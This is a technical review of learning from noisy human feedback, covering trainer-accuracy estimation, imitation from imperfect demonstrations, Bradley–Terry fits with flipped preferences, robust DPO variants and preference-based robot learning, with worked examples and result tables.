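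How well the bonus methods worked also depended on the size of the game, because the influence of their labels faded on a fixed schedule. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 labelled situations, these methods did about as well as learning without a teacher, while Advise still helped. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, responded to such reversals by letting the learner choose among four bonus methods. After each game, the learner updates the weight of every method according to the reward earned. They found this more robust than using a single method in both Pac-Man and a pole-balancing task.

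Real teachers did better than the simulations might suggest. Cederborg and colleagues had volunteers and a simulated teacher label the same recorded Pac-Man moves, then trained learners with Advise on each set of labels. On one board, the average score over 1,000 games was 426 without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers. On another, the averages were 354, 372 and 413, in the same order. The volunteers' labels probably worked better because the simulated teacher was biased against winning strategies other than its own. Instructions also mattered, since learners trained by volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence as approval averaged only 447 and 371 on the two boards.

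### When the assumed accuracy is wrong

If the assumed p is on the correct side of 1/2, an error in it changes how much the labels count relative to the learner's own experience, but not which action has the most support from the labels. Griffith and colleagues tested this with labels on half the moves, 80% of them correct. With p set to 0.55, the labels made almost no difference to Advise. With p set to 1.0, Advise learned faster than with the true value of 0.8, but they warn that overestimating p can leave the learner stuck with a poor policy if labels are rare. For example, with an assumed p of 0.99, a single "right" label makes the learner 99% sure of an action, even though one label in five is wrong. If no more labels arrive, it may never try the better action.

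If the assumed p is on the wrong side of 1/2, the learner interprets every label backwards. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) estimates p for each trainer during learning instead of assuming it. The method starts from a guess at p and combines it with the labels and the learner's own experience to calculate how likely each action is to be right. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate p as the expected share of the trainer's labels that are correct, and repeats both steps. For example, if a trainer has labelled an action "right" 8 times out of 10, and the learner is 90% sure it is right, the new estimate is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 10 = 0.74.

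In the Pac-Man simulation, eight trainers had accuracies (p) spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and the learner's estimates of all eight converged to the true values. This learner outperformed both a learner without trainers and one that assumed p = 0.8 for every trainer. When each trainer worked alone, the one with p = 0.2 was about as useful as the one with p = 0.8, because a learner with the correct p can reverse labels that are usually wrong. With p fixed at 0.8, the bad trainers severely harmed learning.

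Once the learner knows each trainer's accuracy p, it combines their labels by a vote weighted by log(p / (1 - p)). One trainer with p = 0.9 outweighs five with p = 0.6, because odds of 9 to 1 exceed the five trainers' combined odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. A trainer with p = 0.5 has zero weight, and one with p = 0.2 has negative weight.

A single accuracy for each trainer can still be misleading if the trainer is good in some situations and poor in others. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) simulated robots wiping a table and found that the robot that had earned the most reward was not the best adviser. It had specialised in the shorter of two routes and had never visited some situations, so its errors were systematic and tied to the situations it didn't know. Learners earned more reward and learned faster when advised by a robot that had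 earned less reward but had practised on both routes.

### How many votes it takes

If n independent judges with the same accuracy vote on one question, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the majority is wrong to at most exp(-2n × (p - 1/2)²). Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives about 1.5 / (p - 1/2)². The bound is cautious, so the exact numbers are lower:

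| Accuracy of each vote | Votes that guarantee at most 5% error under the bound | Votes actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 150 | about 65 |
| 0.55 | 600 | about 270 |

Halving the distance between p and 1/2 quadruples the number of votes needed. Removing random errors can therefore take many votes when p is close to 1/2, but enough votes will always remove them if p is above 1/2.

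This fails if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that 10% of questions contain a trap that fools every judge, and that each judge is right 89% of the time on the rest. Each judge is then right about 80% of the time overall, but the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many judges vote. If ten judges vote on a trap question, all ten are wrong, and Advise with p = 0.8 would assign their answer a probability above 99.999%.

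Partial overlap between judges' errors also makes their average less reliable. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c, the average of n votes is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n - 1) × c) independent votes. With c = 0.1, 17 judges are about as reliable as 6.5 independent ones, and no number of judges is more reliable than 10 independent ones. Asking one person repeatedly has the same weakness.

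### Demonstrators who sometimes err

A demonstration picks one action from several, so how accurate a demonstrator must be to provide useful evidence depends on the number of actions. Suppose a demonstrator chooses the best of k actions with probability p and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Each wrong action then has probability (1 - p) / (k - 1). The best action is the most likely choice if p is greater than this, which simplifies to p > 1/k. Frogger has five possible moves, so a demonstrator who chooses the best move only 30% of the time chooses each wrong move 17.5% of the time. With enough demonstrations, a learner could work out the best move even though this demonstrator is usually wrong.

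The low threshold requires errors to be spread evenly across the wrong actions. If every error is the same wrong action, the threshold goes back up to 1/2. Real demonstrators probably fall in between, with small mistakes more common than disastrous ones. *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (Huo, Wang and Xu, 2023) models a demonstrator who misperceives the value of each action by a random amount and chooses the one that looks best. With a particular distribution of errors, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(value / noise), where value is the action's long-term true reward and noise is the size of the misperceptions. The best action is then the most common at any noise level, but finding it takes more demonstrations as the noise grows.

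The learning method matters as much as the quality of the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action. With enough data, the policy reproduces the demonstrator's action probabilities, including the errors. If the demonstrator takes the right action 80% of the time, the clone errs on 20% of steps and completes a task that needs ten correct steps in a row only 11% of the time. Mistakes can also take the clone into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes further mistakes.

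By contrast, suppose a learner maximises a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen demonstration of the current situation and 0 otherwise. Each action's expected reward equals its frequency in the demonstrations, so the best policy always takes the most common action. This removes every error that the demonstrator makes only occasionally, but if the demonstrator makes an error most of the time, the learner makes it every time.

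Suppose the ten-step task has nine steps on which the demonstrator is right 80% of the time, and one on which the demonstrator makes the same mistake 60% of the time. The maximising learner gets nine of the ten steps right, while the clone averages 7.6. But if one mistake ruins the task, the maximising learner always fails, and the clone succeeds about 5% of the time. More demonstrations from the same person wouldn't help, because the wrong action would still be the most common one on that step.

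The most common action can also be a bad one when demonstrators are divided among several good actions. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review of imitation methods for planning problems such as routing, notes that drivers may use different strategies in the same conditions. If two good routes each account for 30% of demonstrations and one bad route for 40%, a learner that picks the most common route picks the bad one. The review finds that most real applications use imperfect demonstrations, and that many treat them as optimal.

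### Rewards from a classifier

A learner trained only to match individual actions does not account for where those actions lead. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which compares whole patterns of behaviour. As in other forms of adversarial imitation learning, a classifier's verdicts serve as the reward. GAIL trains the learner to encounter each combination of situation and action as often as the expert does.

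This reward also leads to copying, although the learner is maximising it. The ideal classifier gives each step the score

(expert frequency) / (expert frequency + learner frequency),

a formula set out in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022). Suppose that in some situation the expert takes the right action 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, and the learner has already learned always to take the right one. The right action scores 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 0.44, and the wrong action scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0), or 1. The learner therefore earns more by making the mistake, until it makes it 20% of the time and both actions score 0.5. At that point the classifier can no longer tell the two apart, and as a judge it has J = 0. As *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023) puts it, with a powerful enough classifier the learner's policy ends up equal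 to the expert's.

If some of the "expert" demonstrations come from non-experts, the learner copies them too. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* proves that the learner ends up with a blend of expert and non-expert behaviour, and that the mix depends on how often each group's data contain a given step. A simulated walking robot might learn to walk like the expert when upright but thrash like the non-experts after a fall, and it would also fall as often as the demonstrators did.

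### Methods built for noisy demonstrations

The remedy in the same paper relies on a relation like a + J × (true reward). It trains the classifier with a symmetric loss, in which the penalties for scoring an example z and for scoring it -z always add up to the same constant. Mislabelled examples then scale the classifier's objective and add a constant to it, so the best classifier stays the same as long as the scaling factor is positive.

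In ordinary GAIL with a symmetric loss, that factor is the expert share of the demonstrations minus the expert-like share of the learner's own behaviour. With 60% expert data, it falls to zero and learning stalls when the learner's behaviour is 60% expert-like. The new method, RIL-Co, fills half of the "not expert" class with demonstrations that the classifier already labels as non-expert. The factor then becomes the expert share minus half the learner's expert-like share, so it stays positive until the learner fully matches the expert, provided that more than half of the demonstrations are expert. To keep a classifier from reinforcing its own mistakes, RIL-Co trains two classifiers on separate halves of the data, and each selects the non-expert examples used to train the other.

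The experiments used four simulated robots, with 10,000 expert steps and up to 7,500 steps from five less-trained policies. RIL-Co did best when roughly 20% to 40% of the data was non-expert, but GAIL tended to do better with clean data. Another method, which assumes Gaussian noise around the expert's actions, failed with only 10% non-expert data but did well when the noise was Gaussian.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement of an expert majority. Unlike the other methods, its method, LEOS-IL, uses information about who supplied each demonstration. It models each demonstrator as a mixture of the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions, so differences in how often demonstrators take a given kind of step help to separate good steps from bad. The method alternates between scoring steps and estimating each demonstrator's expertise, and restarts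 if the expertise estimates become nearly equal. It then uses the scores as rewards and keeps refining them while the learner practises.

Six simulated demonstrators each supplied 5,000 steps. In one test, between 10% and 90% of a demonstrator's steps were expert. In the other, only 5% to 15% were. The table compares LEOS-IL with the best of five rivals for each task, and with GAIL trained only on the expert steps, which nobody could pick out in practice:

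| Robot | Expert steps per demonstrator | LEOS-IL | Best rival | GAIL on expert steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10–90% | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,660 |
| | 5–15% | 5,932 | 1,473 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 10–90% | 8,751 | 4,336 | 9,278 |
| | 5–15% | 7,335 | 3,976 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 10–90% | 305 | 116 | 294 |
| | 5–15% | 195 | 49 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 10–90% | 3,959 | 1,187 | 3,703 |
| | 5–15% | 2,962 | 1,140 | 3,533 |

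The competing methods included the one from the 2020 paper, which scored 102 and 2 on Ant in the two tests. These scores are unsurprising because neither test had the expert majority that the method needs. LEOS-IL also had trouble identifying expert steps at first when demonstrators were similarly poor. Depending on the robot, only 43% to 79% of the steps it initially classed as expert were correct, but later refinement raised this to between 88% and nearly 100%.

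These results are impressive, but the conditions favoured the method. The demonstrators were mixtures of one good and one bad policy, as the method assumes, and Pan and colleagues used the true average share of expert steps to set how many steps to treat as expert. Human demonstrators may each make their own kinds of mistakes, and nobody would know the true share.

Evenly spread errors seem to do less harm. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) replaced between 1% and 50% of the demonstrator's actions in the Atari game BeamRider with random ones. The learner scored 11,453 with clean demonstrations and 10,735 with half the actions replaced, compared with 1,918 for the expert, and its scores did not decline steadily in between. Because the method combines imitation with exploration, these scores don't show how much the demonstrations contributed. But they fit the 1/k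 threshold, since a demonstrator who acts randomly half the time still favours the intended action.

Huo and colleagues also look for ways to surpass the demonstrator. They build on D-REX, a method that clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random action to the clone, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. This ranks behaviour without a human judge, and the learner can infer a reward from the ranking. Their theory suggests that surpassing a demonstrator is easier when the demonstrator has plenty of room for improvement and the inferred reward is accurate.

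A learner can also use poor demonstrations without treating their actions as right. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses failed attempts, partial completions and undirected play to teach a robot what its actions lead to. Even a failed attempt can show how to get from an unfamiliar position to one that the expert's demonstrations cover. The paper found that standard methods often made poor use of such data when coverage was sparse, but simple changes let robots succeed from a much wider range of starting positions.

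### Why labels alone can't reveal the accuracy

All these methods need information from outside the labels, because the labels alone can't show whether p, the probability that a label is correct, is above or below 1/2. If a judge approves action X 80% of the time and action Y 20% of the time, X may be the good action with p = 0.8, or Y may be the good action with p = 0.2.

An extra assumption can help determine whether a judge is usually right or usually wrong. For example, if only one of four possible actions is good, a judge with p = 0.8 will mostly approve one action, whereas a judge with p = 0.2 will mostly approve three. In the experiments of Yamagata and colleagues, the points from the game also resolved the ambiguity, because they gave the learner some evidence about which actions were good that didn't depend on the trainers.

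The same problem arises when inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A chess player who always loses could be trying to win and playing terribly, or trying to lose and playing brilliantly. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Any reward function can fit any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, and observing the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help.

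Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are simpler than the true one. For example, if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, the person is perfectly rational and the program has no biases to describe. A learner that gives every demonstrated action a reward of 1 implicitly uses this explanation and treats every mistake as intended.

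The true explanation has to describe a person's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that such an explanation is unlikely to be among the simplest, but acknowledge that simplicity depends partly on the choice of programming language. The point about reversal depends less on that choice, since it holds in any language in which a double negation is short. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't get from observing behaviour alone.

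Very little outside information is needed if the model is narrow enough. The method of Pan and colleagues can get expertise backwards, so that a demonstrator whose steps are 90% expert appears to be 10% expert. They correct this by asking an expert to check five of the method's results and reversing all the results if most of those five are wrong. A single check worked about as well, because their model leaves only one yes-or-no question open, whereas a person whose biases vary between situations leaves many.

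## Theory and experiment: preferences that are sometimes reversed

As with labels, a learner can't tell from comparisons alone whether a judge picks the worse of two outcomes more than half the time. Even when the judge is usually right, what the learner can recover depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors become rarer as the gap in reward between the two outcomes widens. With a constant flip rate e, a recorded choice is correct with probability 1 - e whatever the gap. Christiano and colleagues combined the two models by treating 10% of answers as random, which adds a flip rate of 5% to the Bradley–Terry errors. In the combined model, the chance of a correct choice is e + (1 - 2e) × (the Bradley–Terry chance).

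| Gap in reward | Bradley–Terry | Constant flip, e = 0.1 | Bradley–Terry plus 5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 90% | 61% |
| 1 | 73% | 90% | 71% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 95% |

Under Bradley–Terry, the errors contain information about the gap between two outcomes. A learner can recover the gap from the win rate w by calculating log(w / (1 - w)), so frequent disagreement means that the outcomes are close. Flips that occur at a constant rate don't depend on the gap, so they contain no information about it. When both kinds of error are present, a learner that ignores the flips underestimates large gaps the most. In the last column, it would estimate the gap of 1 as 0.89 and the gap of 6 as only 2.9.

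Real judges may not follow either model exactly. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) assumes only that the chance of a correct choice is at least one half and rises with the gap, because people find similar answers harder to tell apart.

### Fitting Bradley–Terry to constant flips

Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and e = 0.1. In each pair taken alone, the better option wins 90% of the time, which, under Bradley–Terry, corresponds to a gap of log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. But gaps add, so if A were 2.2 above B and B were 2.2 above C, A would be 4.4 above C. A would then beat C 98.8% of the time, but the actual rate is 90%.

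The best fit is a compromise in which each outcome's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair is compared equally often, the fit puts A about 1.63 above B and B about 1.63 above C. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 84% of the time and C 96% of the time, which averages to the correct 90%. The order is right, but the distances are an artefact of the flip rate and of which outcomes happened to be in the pool.

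The same reasoning works for a pool of any size. Take an outcome that is better than a share u of the pool and compare it with randomly chosen opponents. It wins (1 - e) × u of the comparisons by being better and e × (1 - u) by luck, for a total of

e + (1 - 2e) × u.

If each preference is reversed with probability e = 0.2, an outcome better than 90% of the pool wins 74% of its comparisons, and one better than 10% of the pool wins 26%. Whenever e is below 1/2, better outcomes win a larger share of their comparisons, so counting wins gives the right order, and so does a Bradley–Terry fit if all outcomes face the same opponents equally often.

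The fitted order can be wrong when some pairs are never compared. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are in order from best to worst, e is 0.1, and the data compare only W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. The fit matches each comparison exactly with a gap of 2.2, which puts W 2.2 above Z but X 4.4 above Z. X therefore ranks above W, the better answer. Enough direct comparisons of W and X would correct this, but a handful would not. Preference data for language models are usually sparse in this way. Sun and colleagues note that most answers appear in only one comparison, so a reward model has to infer the missing comparisons from similarities between answers.

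Losing the distances between rewards is harmless for some purposes. Sun and colleagues point out that picking the best of several sampled answers requires only the order. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a KL penalty on any reward with the right order improves on the starting policy. This doesn't guarantee finding the best policy, though, and distances matter whenever a learner has to weigh risks. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 10, 9.9 and 0, B for certain is far better than an even chance of A or C. A learner using the fitted rewards, which place B halfway between A and C, would be indifferent.

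### When flips depend on the pair

Flips can also favour a particular feature, such as length. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model but treat every extra 100 words as worth 1 unit of quality. They then score a 100-word answer of quality 2 as 3 and a 300-word answer of quality 1 as 4, so they prefer the longer, worse answer 73% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly, but it recovers a reward that combines quality and length. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of this reward more precise but does not remove the length bias.

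A learner trained on the fitted reward can write long answers every time, even when the overall flip rate looks low. If 10% of pairs are like this one and raters get 5% of the others wrong, the flip rate is about 12%.

The order can change even if raters are right more than half the time about every pair. Suppose the best answer in a large pool uses an unfamiliar method, so raters get 45% of its comparisons wrong but only 5% of all others. The best answer then wins 55% of its comparisons. An ordinary answer that is better than 90% of the pool wins 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 86%, so a model fitted to evenly spread comparisons ranks it above the best answer. The constant-flip formula fails here because e differs between the two answers.

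A bias towards one position on the screen is easier to handle. Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time when the better answer comes first and 75% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, this is equivalent to a constant flip rate of 15%. Nishimori and colleagues prove a general version of this result, using the fact that swapping two answers reverses the label. They extend it to raters who favour one model's answers over another's. Random order doesn't cancel that bias, because the rater favours that model's answer in either position. Their guarantee requires the error rate to be below 1/2 in both directions, so it doesn't cover a rater who always chooses the more famous model's answer and is therefore wrong every time the other answer is better. They acknowledge that their noise model leaves out errors that depend on the particular pair.

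### Direct preference optimization and its corrections

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / beta). Rearranging the formula gives

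reward = beta × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for all answers to one question. It cancels when two answers are compared, so the policy's own probabilities can take the place of rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. If z is the implied reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the DPO loss is -log(1 / (1 + exp(-z))). Training lowers this loss by making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

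The size of a fitted gap therefore matters. With a beta of 0.1, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

Robust DPO (rDPO), proposed by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan in 2024, corrects the loss for a constant flip rate. Write loss(observed) for the DPO loss on the recorded choice and loss(reversed) for the loss on the opposite choice. The corrected loss is

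[(1 - e) × loss(observed) - e × loss(reversed)] / (1 - 2e).

To see why it works, let T be the loss on the true choice and F the loss on the false one. With probability 1 - e the record is right and the numerator is (1 - e)T - eF. With probability e the record is wrong and the numerator is (1 - e)F - eT. The average is

(1 - e)² T - e(1 - e) F + e(1 - e) F - e² T = (1 - 2e) T.

The F terms cancel, and dividing by 1 - 2e leaves T. So, on average, the learner minimises the loss it would have had with correct records.

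The correction has three weaknesses. It requires e, which can't be estimated from the comparisons without further assumptions. Dividing by 1 - 2e also magnifies chance variation, by a factor of 5 at e = 0.4. Finally, the guarantee holds only on average, while a real dataset may contain each pair only once. For a single record, widening the gap in the recorded direction sends loss(observed) towards 0 and makes loss(reversed), which is subtracted, grow without limit, so the corrected loss keeps falling. A flexible model can therefore keep lowering the loss by memorising the records, including the flipped ones.

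Label smoothing, which Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023 under the name cDPO, changes the minus sign to a plus and drops the division: (1 - e) × loss(observed) + e × loss(reversed). It discourages extreme confidence, but it doesn't undo the flips. Suppose raters would truly choose X over Y 80% of the time and a further 10% of records are flipped. With plenty of data on this pair, the three losses lead to different estimates:

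| Loss | Estimated chance that X wins | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing with e = 0.1 | 69% | 0.81 |
| Corrected loss with e = 0.1 | 80% | 1.39 (the true gap) |

Label smoothing moves the estimate further from the truth, in the same direction as the flips, but it has the advantage that it stops pushing the policy towards a recorded choice once the model is confident enough in that choice. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares how hard each loss pushes. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability m, plain DPO pushes with weight 1 - m, label smoothing with 1 - m - e, and the corrected loss with 1 - m + e / (1 - 2e). At e = 0.2, label smoothing stops pushing when m reaches 80%, while the corrected loss still pushes with a weight of 0.33 when m is 100%.

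Symmetric losses, which the robot-imitation method RIL-Co also relies on, don't require e. Because loss(observed) and loss(reversed) add up to a constant, flips only multiply the average loss by 1 - 2e and shift it by a fixed amount, so the best solution stays the same for any e below 1/2. One such loss is the sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + exp(z)), which is the probability the model gives to the opposite of the recorded choice. A record's weight in the gradient is m × (1 - m), so a record the model gives a 5% chance has a weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.95 under plain DPO. Records that contradict what the model has already learned therefore have little effect on training, whether they are flips or correct records of unusual cases.

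With W, X, Y and Z, the sigmoid loss can't establish that W is better than X from the three original pairs either, because rankings with X on top fit them equally well. But a few direct comparisons of W and X would be enough if most were correct. For every pair, the loss falls as the gap widens in the direction of the majority, and only the true ranking would then match the majority on all four pairs. However, the sigmoid loss cannot recover distances, even from clean Bradley–Terry data.

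### Experiments with language models

With unlimited, evenly spread comparisons and a constant flip rate, plain Bradley–Terry or DPO training would get the order right. Experiments test how far this holds with limited data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use differently shaped losses. Its theory covers a limited number of training steps and two groups of examples with opposite preferences. If the groups are tightly clustered and far apart in the model's internal representation, the error on new examples stays close to zero until the flip rate e approaches 1/2. If they overlap, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1 / (1 - 2e)², so going from 10% to 40% flips requires about 16 times as much data.

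They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of statements from Anthropic's model evaluations, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about a willingness to make acausal trades. They chose these sets because the model separates the two sides of the acausal-trade set much more clearly, with a distance of 18.3 between the group averages against 5.1 for the safety set. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the training preferences in steps of 5 percentage points, trained for two passes over the data, and averaged 10 runs. Accuracy on the acausal-trade set held up at higher flip rates, while accuracy on the safety set soon began to fall almost in a straight line towards 50%. The pattern was similar when errors were more common on close pairs. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both sets better and stayed accurate at higher flip rates, while a smaller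 model separated them less well and tolerated fewer flips.

These tests measured whether a model could tell preferred responses from rejected ones, on data much cleaner than ordinary human preferences. Nishimori and colleagues looked at a simpler task and a more realistic one. In the simpler task, a network compared two images of handwritten digits, with the larger digit having the higher reward. It trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes. The table shows how often it then picked the larger digit in new pairs:

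| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (as in Bradley–Terry and DPO) | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp (symmetric) | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged (symmetric) | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.6% |

Performance with the logistic loss fell 9 points at a flip rate of only 10%. The true order was still recoverable in principle, so the model probably memorised the flipped labels over so many passes through a small dataset. The unhinged loss is symmetric but did worst on clean data, so symmetry alone doesn't make a loss good.

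The more realistic task used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, Anthropic's HH and UltraFeedback. After flipping a share of the comparisons, Nishimori and colleagues trained for one pass and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the new answers were more helpful than reference answers. On UltraFeedback, the new answers won this often:

| Method | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
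|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 60.2% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| Corrected loss (rDPO), given the true e | 60.4% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

Even with the true flip rate, the corrected loss was no better than plain DPO. The sigmoid loss did best throughout, but it already led by 3 points without added flips. Some of that lead may come from errors already in the data, and some may have nothing to do with noise. The extra benefit under flips was smaller. From 0% to 40% flips, the sigmoid loss's win rate fell 2.6 points, compared with 4.8 for plain DPO. The differences were smaller still on HH, where answers won more than 79% of the time under every method and flip rate.

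Plain DPO declines only mildly here, but Xu and colleagues quote a result from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) in which raising the flip rate by 10 percentage points could cut the win rate by 30%. The effect varies with the dataset and training method.

Xu and colleagues made the chance of a flipped preference depend on the pair of answers. They used a randomly chosen formula to calculate each pair's flip probability from features such as the answers' lengths, then reversed the pairs whose probability was above 0.8. By adjusting the formula, they could reverse between 10% and 40% of the data. Nearly all preferences in the affected region of the feature space are reversed, so the majority is wrong there.

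The proposed method, FA-DPO, uses each pair's features to estimate the probability that its recorded preference was flipped. If e is this estimate and m is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded choice, FA-DPO trains the policy using (1 - e) × m + e × (1 - m) as the predicted probability that this choice was recorded. It alternates between improving the flip estimates and improving the policy. When e exceeds 1/2, training pushes the policy towards the opposite of the recorded choice.

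The next table gives results for Pythia-1B, a small language model. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the better answer. The win rate comes from a language model that compares the trained policy's answers with the initial policy's.

| Dataset and measure | Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, accuracy | Plain DPO | 68% | 62% | 59% | 55% | 52% |
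| | rDPO | 70% | 66% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| | FA-DPO | 73% | 67% | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | Plain DPO | 67% | 60% | 56% | 65% | 64% |
| | rDPO | 66% | 57% | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| | FA-DPO | 67% | 68% | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| HH Golden, win rate | Plain DPO | 87% | 34% | 30% | 21% | 27% |
| | rDPO | 77% | 83% | 54% | 58% | 54% |
| | FA-DPO | 89% | 89% | 83% | 88% | 79% |

On UltraFeedback, rDPO had a lower win rate than plain DPO at every flip rate, even where its accuracy was higher. On HH Golden, where the chosen and rejected answers differ more sharply, rDPO did far better than plain DPO once preferences were flipped. A correction built for a constant flip rate can therefore help or hurt when the flips follow a pattern. The UltraFeedback win rates are also erratic, since plain DPO's rose by 8 points when the flip rate went from 20% to 30%, so small differences between them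 mean little.

FA-DPO's strong results come from favourable conditions. The added flips followed the same type of formula that FA-DPO fits, although Xu and colleagues made the test harder by giving the method only the length features, which are the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference in length. FA-DPO can therefore learn that pairs of very unequal length are unreliable, but it can't represent a bias in which raters make mistakes only when the worse answer is longer. It also depends on the policy learning mostly correct patterns before the flip estimates start to dominate training. On HH Golden with 20% flips, leaving out an initial period devoted to the flip estimates cut accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

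### Experiments with simulated robots

Robotics studies usually replace the human with a program that has access to the true reward, compares two short clips of behaviour, and gives the wrong answer at a chosen rate. The learner fits a reward function to these answers, trains to maximise it, and then submits new clips for comparison. Early wrong answers can therefore affect which behaviour appears in later clips.

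Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, built a filter for this setting that drops comparisons if the recorded choice is too improbable under the current reward function, using a limit that tightens over time. If the reward function gives the recorded choice a probability below 1 in 1,000, the filter reverses the choice. The method first trains the reward function on a measure of how novel each situation is, to make the filter's early decisions less arbitrary. The following table compares RIME with alternatives at a flip rate of 30%. All of them build on PEBBLE, a standard method with no protection against flips. The first two columns show total rewards and the last two show success rates.

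| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE with a symmetric loss | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| PEBBLE without the most surprising comparisons | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing did about as badly as no protection, as the theory would suggest. The symmetric loss helped on most tasks, but filtering helped more. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the runs varied widely. For example, RIME's success rate on the hammer task had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points.

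More comparisons can partly compensate for flipped preferences. With 500 comparisons on the walking task, RIME scored 909 at a flip rate of 10% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the comparisons at 30% raised the score to 741. By the 1 / (1 - 2e)² rule, full compensation for the extra flips would need about four times as many comparisons. Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no robotics background teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students' choices disagreed with an expert's reward function nearly 40% of the time, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons.

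A different approach is to keep every reward function that agrees with enough of the data. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, collect comparisons in batches of ten and discard a reward function only if it contradicts more than a set number in a batch. If that number is two, a reward function must agree with at least eight to be kept. On a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, reversing 30% of the comparisons lowered the score of a PEBBLE-style baseline from 143 to 43 and that of the new method from 138 to 111. On a walking task, the baseline fell from 444 to 277 and the new method from 459 to 417.

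These tests set the method's allowance to the true flip rate. Setting the allowance to 30% when the actual rate was 20% made little difference, but setting it to zero did serious harm. The theoretical guarantee requires that no batch have a higher share of errors than the allowance. If each comparison had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches of ten would contain more than two errors, and each of those batches could eliminate the correct reward function.

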